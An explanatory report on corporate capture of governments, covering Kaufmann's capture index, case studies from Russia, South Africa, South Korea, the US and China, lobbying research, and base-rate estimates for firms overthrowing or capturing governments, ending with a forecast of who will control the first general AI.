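Researchers tried to extend the survey to the rest of the world, and in 2004 the World Economic Forum asked executives in 104 countries a few questions about capture. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, the answers indicated little capture in Scandinavia but much more in many other countries, including the United States and Brazil. In rich countries, executives tended to report little bribery of officials but a good deal of capture, including legal or nearly legal kinds. The Forum later shortened its survey and dropped the questions.

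Kaufmann therefore built his index from data that other organisations already published. It runs from 1996 to 2022 in nine three-year periods and uses 19 variables, in three components:

- Rule of law (five variables): corruption in the legislature, the judiciary, the executive and the media, and a lack of independence in the high court.
- Political access and policy (six variables): how far wealth determines political power, whether donations to campaigns are disclosed, vote buying, spending on favoured groups instead of the general public, how well leaders justify their policies, and how widely they consult.
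- Enabling environment (eight variables): four indicators of the quality of governance, and the shares of income and wealth held by the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent.

The first two components come from Varieties of Democracy, a large dataset on political institutions. The third uses the World Bank's governance indicators and the World Inequality Database. Kaufmann ranks the countries on each component from 0 (least captured) to 100 (most captured), then averages the three ranks.

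Former Soviet countries, South Asia and the Middle East have the highest average scores. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America come next, followed by the developing countries of East Asia and the Caribbean, then Central and Eastern Europe. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands score very low. In 61 of the 172 countries, scores changed by at least ten points between the first period and the last. Kaufmann warns that differences smaller than about five to eight points mean little.

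Rich democracies look worse on this index than on ordinary measures of corruption, and Kaufmann wrote in 2024 that the gap is especially wide for the United States, Britain and Chile. He argues that powerful people in countries with strong courts have good reason to get the law changed instead of breaking it. The American score has risen substantially since 1996. It rose sharply after Donald Trump took office in 2017 and began to fall after he left, but it is still far below Russia's. *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard* (The Economist, 2025) gives Russia's score as 90, while *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'* (Kaufmann, 2025) charts the American score on an axis that stops at 40.

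That lecture, from June 2025, still presented the index as preliminary and used scores that ended in 2022, before Trump's second term. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) is newer, but it measures perceived corruption rather than capture. On its scale, where 100 means very clean, the United States scored 64, France 66 and Britain 70.

### Why the index overstates capture by firms

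Kaufmann counted politicians and parties as possible captors so that he could score dictatorships and democracies on the same scale. He distinguishes capture by outsiders from capture by the state's own leaders, but both raise a country's score. Tunisia under President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali is an example of the second kind. His family owned at least 220 firms that benefited from his government's rules.

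The index's total can mislead anyone interested in capture by companies. Russia's score worsened as Vladimir Putin gained power over the country's richest businessmen, so the index recorded more capture while firms were losing control. Hungary's score also worsened substantially over the period. In 1999, Hungary had been among the countries where managers reported the least buying of laws, and Viktor Orbán's government led the later capture.

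Leaving out dictatorships would remove only some of these cases. Poland was a democracy when its governing party, Law and Justice, took control of the constitutional court and the public media between 2015 and 2023. *State capture is a growing threat* calls this mainly a power grab.

The index also can't show how many governments are captured, because Kaufmann uses ranks, so some countries must score near 100 however clean the world is. Inequality makes up about a sixth of the total score, so a country where the richest 1 percent own a great deal will look more captured even if they have never influenced a law. None of the 19 variables directly records what a firm did, so only individual cases can show who was in charge.

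### Russia's oligarchs, 1995 to 2003

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and parliament opposed selling the big oil companies. To get around this, the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend the government money and hold its shares in major companies as security. President Boris Yeltsin approved the scheme, known as loans for shares, in August. If the government failed to repay by September 1996, the banks could sell the shares, which in practice they sold to their own associates.

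Some banks ran, and won, the auctions in which they were supposed to compete for the right to lend. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, handled the auction for the oil company Yukos, and a company linked to Menatep won 45 percent of the shares for a loan of $159 million. Potanin's bank ran the auction for the metals producer Norilsk Nickel. The organisers disqualified a rival's bid of about $355 million, and Potanin's side won with $170 million.

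The timing gave the new owners a strong interest in the presidential election of June 1996. Yeltsin was deeply unpopular at the start of the year, and his Communist opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, threatened to reverse the privatisations. A group of leading businessmen, soon known as the oligarchs, agreed to back Yeltsin. They paid for much of his campaign and helped choose who ran it. Two of them, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, had great influence over the main television channels, which strongly supported him. Yeltsin won the second round in July by about 54 percent to 40. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders kept the companies. Potanin became a deputy prime minister and Berezovsky a senior official on the Security Council.

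Even then, the oligarchs were divided. In 1997 the government sold a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest to a group that included Potanin. Gusinsky and Berezovsky had backed a losing bid, and their television channels attacked the ministers responsible. Yeltsin removed Berezovsky from the Security Council that November, a little over a year after appointing him.

Berezovsky helped Putin win the presidency in 2000 and soon regretted it. In July that year, Putin told a meeting of leading businessmen that "you have yourselves formed this very state" (quoted in Hellman and Kaufmann), and that they should not blame it for reflecting them. By then Gusinsky had already spent several days in jail. He and Berezovsky both left the country within months, and the state gas company took over Gusinsky's television channel in 2001.

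Khodorkovsky stayed, financed opposition parties and publicly challenged Putin about corruption. Armed officers arrested him at a Siberian airport in October 2003. The authorities charged him with fraud and tax evasion and presented Yukos with tax bills far larger than it could pay. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him in 2013.

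From about 1995 to 2000, the businessmen had more power than the government over questions that affected their own companies. The strongest evidence is the 1996 election, when Yeltsin needed their money and television channels to survive politically. But they never controlled the police or the courts, and most of their wealth depended on ownership rights that the state had granted cheaply and could take back, so they had little to bargain with once a popular president no longer needed them.

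### The Gupta family and South Africa, 2009 to 2018

The Guptas were three brothers from India who moved to South Africa in the 1990s and went into computers, mining and the media. They befriended Jacob Zuma before he became president in 2009 and brought his son Duduzane into their businesses.

The family's most valuable privilege was a say in who held office. According to Just Security's *Is the U.S. Becoming a Captured State?*, the Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry, later found that Zuma had removed a minerals minister who refused to cooperate with the family and replaced him with Mosebenzi Zwane, whose appointment the family had sought. In 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that one of the brothers had offered him the finance ministry and 600 million rand, and that he had refused both.

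With allies in place, the Guptas and Zuma's family obtained public contracts for which they did no work. GSDRC's *Is state capture coming to the United States* also notes that public bodies favoured companies linked to the Guptas and often overpaid them. Just Security estimates the country's losses at between $3 billion and $17 billion, a wide range that mainly reflects how hard the money is to trace.

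Zuma's government also disabled the bodies that might have stopped this. The tax authority dismissed or pushed out more than 2,000 experienced people during a restructuring that its new head worked on with the consulting firm Bain & Company. The number of prosecutors fell by 22 percent, and a new chief prosecutor refused to investigate anyone close to Zuma. The intelligence ministry opened a baseless investigation of the public protector, Thuli Madonsela, an official watchdog who was looking into Zuma's conduct.

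Madonsela published her findings in 2016 anyway and called for a judicial inquiry. Zuma resisted until a court ordered him in December 2017 to appoint one. Days later his party, the African National Congress, chose Cyril Ramaphosa as its new leader, and in February 2018 it forced Zuma to resign. By then the Guptas had moved to Dubai.

The commission held more than 400 hearings on live television and published its report in 2022. According to International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025), it found a conspiracy between people inside and outside the South African state. Punishment has been slow. Zuma went to prison in 2021 for refusing to testify, not for corruption, and served about two months. His supporters rioted, which cost perhaps 0.8 percent of GDP, according to *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard*. The United Arab Emirates refused to extradite the Guptas. Ramaphosa's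 government repaired much of the tax authority but had less success with the prosecution service. Many of the commission's recommendations have yet to be carried out.

The Guptas and Zuma wanted the same things for most of the nine years, so it is hard to say who was in charge. Few businessmen anywhere have had as much say over ministers as the Guptas did. But they exercised it through Zuma, who alone could sign the appointments, and their power ended with his presidency. They also don't fit the picture of a corporate giant well. Their fortune came largely from the capture itself, and they mostly wanted contracts and jobs, whereas the firms in the 1999 survey had been buying laws.

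### Samsung and the South Korean presidency, 2014 to 2022

Samsung is South Korea's largest business group, and the Lee family has run it since its founding. In 2014 a heart attack incapacitated the chairman, Lee Kun-hee. His son, Lee Jae-yong, needed more control of the group, and in 2015 Samsung proposed a merger of two of its companies that would give it to him. Some shareholders objected that the terms were unfair to them. The state pension fund, a large shareholder, voted in favour, and the merger narrowly passed.

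During the same period, Samsung gave money to foundations controlled by Choi Soon-sil, a friend of President Park Geun-hye, and bought horses for Choi's daughter, a competitive rider. Journalists exposed Choi's influence over the president in October 2016, and enormous crowds demanded that Park leave office. Parliament impeached her that December by 234 votes to 56, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

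The courts took much longer to settle what Samsung had done. In August 2017 a court sentenced Lee to five years in prison for bribery and related crimes. In February 2018 an appeal court concluded that he had largely given in to pressure from President Park, and freed him with a shorter, suspended sentence. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial. In January 2021 the judges in the retrial found that Lee had willingly paid bribes of 8.6 billion won, about $8 million, and had implicitly asked Park to help him take over the group. They sent him back to prison with a sentence of two and a half years.

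Lee was paroled within seven months. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had helped investigate the scandal as a prosecutor, pardoned him in August 2022, citing the needs of the economy. Two months later Lee became executive chairman of Samsung Electronics. Yoon's predecessor had pardoned Park, whose sentences totaled 22 years, in December 2021. In a separate case, the courts acquitted Lee of fraud over the merger, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025.

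Neither side controlled the other. Park could ask Samsung, South Korea's most powerful company, for money and expect to get it, and Lee could expect something in return. The exchange lasted about two years. Samsung stood to gain help with a family succession, including a pension fund's vote, which is closer to buying a single official decision than to capturing a country's lawmaking.

Samsung's ability to escape lasting punishment is older and has survived several changes of government. Two earlier presidents pardoned Lee's father, one in 1997 after a conviction for bribing a former president and the other in 2009 after a conviction for tax evasion. Each president could openly defend his pardon as good for an economy that depended on Samsung, so the company didn't need secret control of the state to obtain it.

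## What has limited the political power of large firms?

Samsung's leaders have so far escaped lasting punishment, but other firms that looked just as secure have lost most of their political power. The five main limits on large firms have been the state's control of force and law, conflict between firms, elections and public attention, courts and antitrust law, and firms' need for public licences and contracts. These limits have often worked slowly. The Southern Pacific Railroad and Standard Oil each stayed dominant for about thirty years before American voters or judges acted against them.

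### Five limits

A government can end a company's powers by law and send police to enforce that law, while few companies since the nineteenth century have had armed forces of their own. Most corporate wealth also consists of shares, contracts and land titles, which have value only while the state upholds them. Russian officers arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003 although he was the richest man in the country. The state's power limits a firm only if the people in charge of the police are willing to use them against it.

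Firms also oppose each other. A rule that helps one company often hurts another, and the losers have the money and expertise to fight it. American banks, for example, have tried for decades to stop credit unions (non-profit lenders owned by their members) from taking on more customers. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that the banks have repeatedly lost in Congress, despite being far richer. The credit unions had a friendly small-town image and a federal agency devoted to keeping them healthy. But the winners were other lenders, so conflict between firms doesn't guarantee that the public benefits.

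Elections limit firms when many voters care about an issue, because a politician who sides with an unpopular company may lose office. Swiss business associations were united against popular initiatives on executive pay and immigration, and lost both votes (Culpepper, 2021). But they defeated an inheritance tax by persuading the press and the public that it would kill small and medium-sized businesses.

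Judges with secure jobs don't need donations or votes, and a lawsuit can force a company to answer questions and hand over documents. Antitrust law forbids firms to monopolise a market or agree not to compete, and it allows courts to break companies up. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, after state lawsuits had failed to stop the company.

Finally, many firms can't operate without a licence or a public contract, which officials can withhold without proving a crime. The Chinese payments company Ant Group needed a licence as a financial holding company, and Daily Sabah reported in 2023 that paying a large fine had cleared the way for one. But governments depend on firms too. Technology companies produced 17.7 percent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests that such firms could deter strict oversight by threatening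 to leave.

### The Southern Pacific Railroad, 1879 to 1911

California's railway to the eastern United States opened in 1869, built with generous public subsidies. Its owner, the Central Pacific, later called the Southern Pacific, soon controlled almost all transport into, out of and within the state. Gendzel's *The People versus the Octopus* reports that the company raised its rates when the goods it carried became more valuable, taking most of the profit from their sale. It also demanded money and land from towns that wanted a connection. In 1872 one of its owners, Charles Crocker, threatened to make grass grow in the streets of Los Angeles if the city council didn't pay.

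A new state constitution in 1879 included measures to regulate and tax the railroad. In response, the company's lobbyists and lawyers bribed legislators, judges, officials and newspaper editors, and its agents controlled party conventions and regulatory decisions. Reformers campaigned against the company in the 1890s and 1900s without success.

Hiram Johnson, who had prosecuted San Francisco's corrupt political boss, was elected governor of California in 1910 on a promise to kick the railroad out of politics. In 1911, 32 years after the constitution of 1879, the legislature passed new railroad regulation. That October, voters approved by three to one a set of amendments that let citizens propose laws (the initiative), repeal them (the referendum) and remove officials from office (the recall).

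Gendzel describes this mainly as voters defeating a monopoly. Fox and Hounds Daily's *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011), an opinion piece, presents Johnson as a politician who picked a conveniently unpopular enemy. It points out that oil companies, farmers, banks and manufacturers backed Johnson because they were unhappy customers of the railroad, whose influence was already fading. Californians had resented the Southern Pacific for decades without beating it, so other businesses' support may well have been decisive.

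The railroad stayed in business until Union Pacific absorbed it in 1996. Other companies soon learned to use Johnson's reforms. In the 1920s private power companies spent more than half a million dollars against three initiatives to create a public hydroelectric authority, and voters rejected all three. In 1936 national retailers paid for a referendum campaign that repealed a tax on chain stores. Gendzel concludes that the side that spends more usually wins, and that spending is most effective when used to defeat a proposal.

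### Standard Oil, 1879 to 1911

When John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, it had less than 4 percent of American oil refining and more than 250 competitors, according to EBSCO. By 1879 it controlled about 90 percent of the industry (Pusey 2026, *Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup*), having bought out rivals and negotiated secret discounts with railroads. Standard also paid politicians. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters showing that one of its executives had sent large sums to Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio. Foraker said the money was for legal work.

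States sued Standard Oil before the federal government did. Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* counts 33 suits against the company between 1880 and 1911. Ohio's supreme court ordered it to dissolve in 1892, but Standard moved its assets to a New Jersey company outside the court's reach, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Doing the Job Congress Wouldn’t Do*. Congress had passed a national antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890, but the federal government seldom enforced it against industrial monopolies. In 1895 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by exempting manufacturers, according to Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

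Public attention and a rival company helped revive the law. The journalist Ida Tarbell wrote a hostile history of Standard Oil for *McClure's* magazine and published it as a book in 1904. Tarbell's brother William was treasurer of Pure Oil, one of Standard's main competitors, and gave her inside information. His boss was a leading witness before the federal commission whose investigation preceded the government's suit. In May 1911, 32 years after Standard reached its 90 percent share, the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 companies.

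By the time Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, new oil fields and competitors such as Texaco and Gulf had already cut its share of refining to less than 70 percent. The owners didn't lose money in the breakup. They received shares in all the successor companies, and Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

The Cato Institute, a pro-market think tank, takes this as evidence that the court's remedy failed. The break-up did not make Rockefeller poorer, but it did replace one management with many. For example, headquarters had called a chemist's plan to use a new refining process on a large scale "foolhardy", but Standard Oil of Indiana adopted it once it was independent. Exxon and Chevron both descend from the successor companies, so the oil industry remained rich and influential, although a single firm no longer ran most of it.

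### Ant Group and Alibaba from 2020

Jack Ma founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and controlled its affiliate Ant Group. Ant ran Alipay, a payment service with a billion users, and its lending business was challenging China's biggest state-owned banks, according to Fortune's *Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group* (2023). In October 2020 Ma criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities stopped Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. Many observers thought the speech had provoked them, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023).

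Regulators fined Alibaba $2.75 billion in 2021. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma was giving up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to 6.2 percent, according to The Millennial Source's *China fines Ant Group 7.1 billion yuan (US$984 million)* (2023). The central bank fined Ant $984 million that July, which signalled the end of the campaign. Alipay was sixteen years old when regulators stopped the listing, so even if it had been dominant from its first day, China acted in half the time the United States took in its two cases.

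Ma and his companies remained rich. In July 2023 a share buyback plan valued Ant at $78.5 billion, a little over a quarter of the $280 billion that investors had expected in 2020, according to Fortune's *Ant Group will buy back shares to ease investor pressure* (2023). Alibaba was still worth $234 billion. Ma had lost more than half of his $61 billion fortune but still had tens of billions of dollars. Even so, he had little ability to defy the government.

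The Chinese government had a public-interest reason to act, because Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but carried little of the risk, since other lenders provided most of the money. But the crackdown also protected state banks from a competitor and punished a critic. Deccan Herald's *Jack Ma's clash with China costs Ant, Alibaba $850 billion* reports that Ant eased its competition with state-backed banks. China had no independent court or free press that could investigate which motive mattered most.

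### When does business win?

Culpepper (2010) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much attention voters pay to an issue. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of workers can lose their jobs, but the public rarely follows the rules. Culpepper found that legislators mostly deferred to organised managers, who had better lobbyists and were seen as experts. Campaign donations mattered much less. When voters did care, as they did about executive pay, managers had less influence.

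However, low salience can be a result of business power as well as a source of it. For example, a firm can help keep a rule out of the news by persuading journalists that the rule is too technical to interest readers.

In *American Business and Political Power*, Mark Smith found that business was weakest in American lawmaking after the Second World War on the issues where companies agreed with each other. He used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify these issues, which included tax rates, air pollution and liability for dangerous products. They also tend to attract voters' attention, and business lost in the legislature unless the public was on its side. A company that wants a narrow exemption has fewer allies but faces less scrutiny.

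*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of American lobbying, followed 98 issues for four years and drew on more than 300 interviews. The issues came from lobbyists picked at random from disclosure reports, who were each asked what issue was taking up most of their time that week. Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The richer side won only about half the time, and differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

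Money mattered so little partly because rich and poor groups often worked together, so both sides had wealthy members. Changing any law was also difficult. In 1999, telephone companies and nearly a hundred supporting groups asked Congress to abolish a telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed the bill with only two votes against, but the Senate never acted on it.

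*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the same 98 issues. When others opposed them, business groups did no better than citizen groups. Business had a clear advantage only in the rare cases when no one opposed it, as when a company sought funding for army helicopters. Members of the team explain in Good Authority that citizen groups without opponents, such as those seeking changes to criminal justice, were more often ignored.

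These results may understate the power of large firms. If existing law already suits an industry, the industry wins whenever nothing changes, and a study of attempted changes may undercount its past victories. Asking lobbyists what they are working on also misses proposals that nobody made because they seemed hopeless.

A more pessimistic study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), covers 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. Gilens and Page recorded whether each change happened within four years, then estimated how strongly the outcome was related to the views of people with average incomes, the views of people richer than 90 percent of the population, and the positions of interest groups.

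| Predictor | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th income percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th income percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens seemed to have almost no independent influence once the affluent and interest groups were taken into account. In *Testing Inferences about American politics*, Bashir (2015) objects that the two income groups mostly wanted the same things, which makes their effects hard to separate. The correlation between their views was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlation and a true coefficient of about 0.4 for average citizens, and the method still estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens disputed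 the simulation in a published reply. The original estimate had a standard error of only 0.08, which would make a true value of 0.4 very unlikely, but Bashir argues that such standard errors are too small when the predictors overlap this much.

Bashir also found that when the two income groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent. But average citizens more often preferred to keep existing policy, which is the usual outcome, so this doesn't show that the two groups had equal influence. The full model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines American policy.

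The interest-group result matters more for corporate power than the argument over income, which concerns well-paid voters rather than companies. Bashir's simulation does little to weaken that result. The result is also compatible with the finding that money rarely decides a lobbying contest. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a small top tier of established groups has real influence, while the total spending on each side tends to cancel out. On the evidence as a whole, large firms win most reliably on narrow questions that nobody else contests.

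### Do the limits protect the public?

Societies may eventually bring dominant firms under control, but this can take decades. California took about three decades from 1879 to curb the Southern Pacific. Voters and courts may also deserve less credit than they get, because both American companies were already in decline when they lost. Competition had cut into Standard's market, and the Southern Pacific's influence was waning before Johnson ran, so neither case shows that voters or judges could have defeated the firm at its peak.

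Restraining large firms can also leave the public no better off, because a contest between a firm and a ruler protects citizens only if they can hold the ruler to account. Putin ended the oligarchs' independence and kept the power for himself, and Ma's defeat left Chinese citizens with no more say over their government than before. Culpepper describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis while making deals with German carmakers. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer warns that governments and technology companies may combine their power instead of checking each other.

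The historical record probably makes restraint look more common than it is, because lawsuits and inquiries leave documents, while a firm that quietly keeps its influence may leave very few. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 firms each came to dominate a government and 40 were eventually restrained. If historians wrote about 30 of those 40 but only 10 of the other 60, a reader might conclude that 75 percent of dominant firms were restrained, when the true figure was 40 percent.

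## What base rates does the record support?

Since 1950, no firm seems to have overthrown or replaced the government of a rich democracy. A rough count of countries and years puts the risk below about 1.3 percent per country per decade. Capture of a country's lawmaking is far more common where institutions are weak. Depending on the threshold used, lawmaking was captured in 20, 50 or 75 percent of the post-communist countries surveyed in 1999. Nobody appears to have published a base rate for corporate capture itself, so any estimate has to come from lists of cases.

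### Choosing the event, the unit and the period

A firm overthrows or replaces a government when its own actions are decisive in unlawfully removing a national government, or when it starts governing the country itself. The natural unit is the country-year, which is one country observed for one year. A period from 1950 to 2024 gives 75 years. European states no longer grant companies charters to govern territory, so the period starts after company rule ended in North Borneo in 1946. This start date also excludes Honduras in 1911.

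Capture of lawmaking lasts for years. A country that firms had captured in 1996 was probably still captured in 1997, and counting country-years would treat this as two events. A better unit is a decade for a country's largest firm. The firm counts as having captured lawmaking if, for much of that decade, it gets the statutes, decrees and court rulings it wants across many fields.

### The formulas

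Let k be the number of events and N the number of units observed.

- **Frequency:** k / N. When k is zero the result is zero, which would mean that the event is impossible. A few thousand quiet years can't establish that.
- **Corrected estimate:** (k + 1) / (N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event. It follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. For something as unusual as a firm toppling a government, that assumption probably makes the estimate too high.
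- **Upper bound when k is zero:** about 3 / N. If the true yearly probability is p, the chance of seeing no event in N independent years is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3 / N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Any higher p would have made a blank record very unlikely.
- **Chance of at least one event in T years:** 1 − (1 − p)^T.

Take 30 rich democracies over 75 years, both round numbers chosen for illustration, with no case of a firm replacing the government.

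1. N = 30 × 75 = 2,250 country-years.
2. The corrected estimate is 1 / 2,252, or 0.044 percent a year. Over ten years that comes to 0.44 percent per country.
3. The 95 percent upper bound is 3 / 2,250, or 0.13 percent a year. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.00133)^10, or 1.3 percent per country.

These figures are for a single country. The chance that it happens in at least one of the thirty countries within ten years is about 12 percent on the corrected estimate, with an upper bound of 33 percent.

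The answer doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. Spain was a dictatorship until the 1970s and South Korea until the 1980s, so 2,250 country-years is too many. If ten of the thirty countries count for only 35 years each, N falls to 1,850 and the ten-year bound rises to 1.6 percent.

### Is the zero right?

The main cases since 1950 are Iran, Guatemala, the Congo and Chile, and none of them was a rich democracy.

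The best-known list of coups can't confirm the zero. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts only attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state. It includes Iran in 1953, because Iranians carried out the overthrow, but excludes 18 candidate events as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. A coup by a company that hired exiles and mercenaries, as Sam Zemurray did in Honduras, would also have been excluded, so the list would show no coups by firms even if there had been several. The zero rests instead on general knowledge, because historians are unlikely to have missed a firm overthrowing the government of France or Japan by force.

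Takeovers by legal means are harder to rule out. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts) lists eight billionaires who have held their country's top executive office. At least three led rich democracies: Silvio Berlusconi in Italy, Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic and Donald Trump in the United States. All three came to power through elections, so none meets the definition above. But if a business owner taking office counted as a firm replacing the government, k would be 3 and the corrected estimate would be 1.8 percent per country per decade, four times the estimate with no cases.

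### Weak states and very large firms

Changing the reference class changes the result more than correcting the inputs does. The table uses invented round numbers for the last two denominators. For countries outside the rich democracies, it subtracts 2,250 from a total of about 12,000 country-years since 1950. It also uses a looser test for these countries, counting cases in which a firm contributed to a government's fall but wasn't decisive. With three or four events, the upper bound is about 7.8 / N or 9.2 / N instead of 3 / N.

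| Reference class | Events (k) | Units (N) | Ten-year estimate | Ten-year upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rich democracies, firm decisive | 0 | 2,250 country-years | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| All other countries, firm contributed | 4 | 9,750 country-years | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 40 weak states in 1950–1974, firm contributed | 3 | 1,000 country-years | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Ten dominant firms in rich democracies, firm decisive | 0 | 75 firm-decades | 1.3% | 3.9% |

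The upper bound is higher for rich democracies than for all other countries, even though rich democracies had no cases and the others had four. The bound is higher because there are fewer country-years of data for rich democracies, so finding no cases rules out less, not because the danger there is greater.

The figure for weak states leaves out Chile, whose government was not weak. It is about nine times the estimate for rich democracies, but some of that gap comes from the looser test and from choosing the class after seeing the cases. The class covers 1950 to 1974 because the coups fell in those years.

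The last row gives the chance that a given dominant firm replaces its government within a decade. Counting only extraordinarily large firms makes the estimate more relevant to the largest technology companies, but leaves little evidence. With only five such firms observed for three decades each, N is 15, and the upper bound is about 18 percent even if none of them replaced its government, so the record is almost uninformative.

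### Capture of a country's lawmaking

The 1999 survey of firms is the best source for this kind of capture. Hellman and Schankerman classed ten of 20 countries as high-capture (50 percent). If capture means that more than 30 percent of managers felt significant effects from bought laws, only four countries qualify (20 percent). At a threshold of 10 percent of managers, 15 qualify (75 percent). These rates are the share of countries that were captured in 1999, not the chance that a country free of capture will become captured in the next ten years.

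For rich democracies there is no comparable survey, and Kaufmann's index only ranks countries against each other. Tracking the largest firm in each of 30 countries over seven and a half decades gives 225 firm-decades. If none of these included a capture, the corrected estimate is 0.4 percent per decade. Counting Samsung's dealings with President Park as a capture raises it to 0.9 percent. A critic using Hellman and Kaufmann's looser definition, which includes legal lobbying, might count 20 of the 225 firm-decades, which would raise the estimate to 9 percent. This range comes almost entirely from disagreement about what capture is, and more historical research would do little to narrow it. Counting only the largest firms also leaves out Berlusconi, whose television company was influential but was not Italy's largest firm.

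### How do coups, covert operations and billionaires compare?

Soldiers and officials try to overthrow governments far more often than firms do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950. Over some 12,000 country-years, that is about 4 percent per country per year. In Powell and Thyne's original data, 227 of 457 attempts succeeded.

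Few countries are close to the worldwide average. About half of all states have had no coup attempt, and the 457 attempts took place in 94 states. Europe had only 12, of which four succeeded. If Europe had about 30 states on average, four successes in 61 years is a rate of 0.22 percent per country per year. The upper bound for firms in rich democracies, 0.13 percent, is more than half of that. So the lack of recorded cases doesn't prove that rich democracies are much safer from firms than Europe, including its dictatorships, was from its own officers and politicians.

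Even coups are hard to count. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets and accepted only 450. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 1,000 events from 1945 to 2023, or 795 without its 205 conspiracies. On their project page, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the rest. Corporate capture is less clearly defined than a coup, so counts of it should vary even more.

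Powerful states also remove foreign governments. For *Covert Regime Change*, Lindsey O'Rourke compiled a dataset of American attempts during the Cold War, including assassinations, sponsored coups and secret aid to dissidents. According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), she found 64 covert and six overt attempts between 1947 and 1989, and 39 percent of the covert ones replaced the leader. Firms had a known or alleged part in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo and Chile. If all four are in the dataset, they make up 6 percent of the covert attempts. O'Rourke tested whether economic interests explain the operations and concluded that national security explains them better, which fits the archival work on Guatemala.

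Business owners have had more success by running for office. Krcmaric and colleagues report in Good Authority that of 2,072 billionaires drawn from the 2017 Forbes list, 242, or 11.7 percent, had sought or held a formal political position, and all but eight of those had held one. Billionaires won 80 percent of the 198 direct elections they ran in. About 29 percent of billionaires in autocracies entered politics, compared with 5 percent in democracies and 3.7 percent in the United States.

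These figures are shares of people over their careers so far, so they can't be compared with a yearly rate for countries. Holding office also isn't the same as capturing a government. Many of the Chinese billionaires sat in a parliament that has little power, and some may have joined to protect their fortunes from the state. The low rate in democracies isn't very reassuring, though. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires there seldom need office because they can fund candidates and shape the news instead.

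### Who will control the first general AI?

A forum post on a related question shows how much such estimates can shift. Its author tried to forecast whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence, defining control as making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The author counted how many technologies on Bill Anderson-Samways's list of important technologies since the 1880s the US government had controlled. The counts include fractions because some inventions had several developers.

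| Reference class | Under US government control | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 5.4 of 15.5 | 35% |
| Other years | 2.3 of 12 | 19% |
| High-cost projects | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Low- and medium-cost projects | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

Training the most capable AI models is expensive, so one suggestion was to give the high-cost projects triple weight, which produced 31 percent. But three cases out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 69 percent.

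The author called the work exploratory and acknowledged that the samples are small, that the list dates some technologies from a scientific breakthrough and others from a later stage, and that it omits important cases such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The author also acknowledged that the split between war and peace mostly separates one long stretch of the twentieth century from all other years, so something else about that period may explain the difference. A commenter added that academics invented neural networks with little government involvement, so a list that credits inventions to their first developers would already have classed AI as outside government control.

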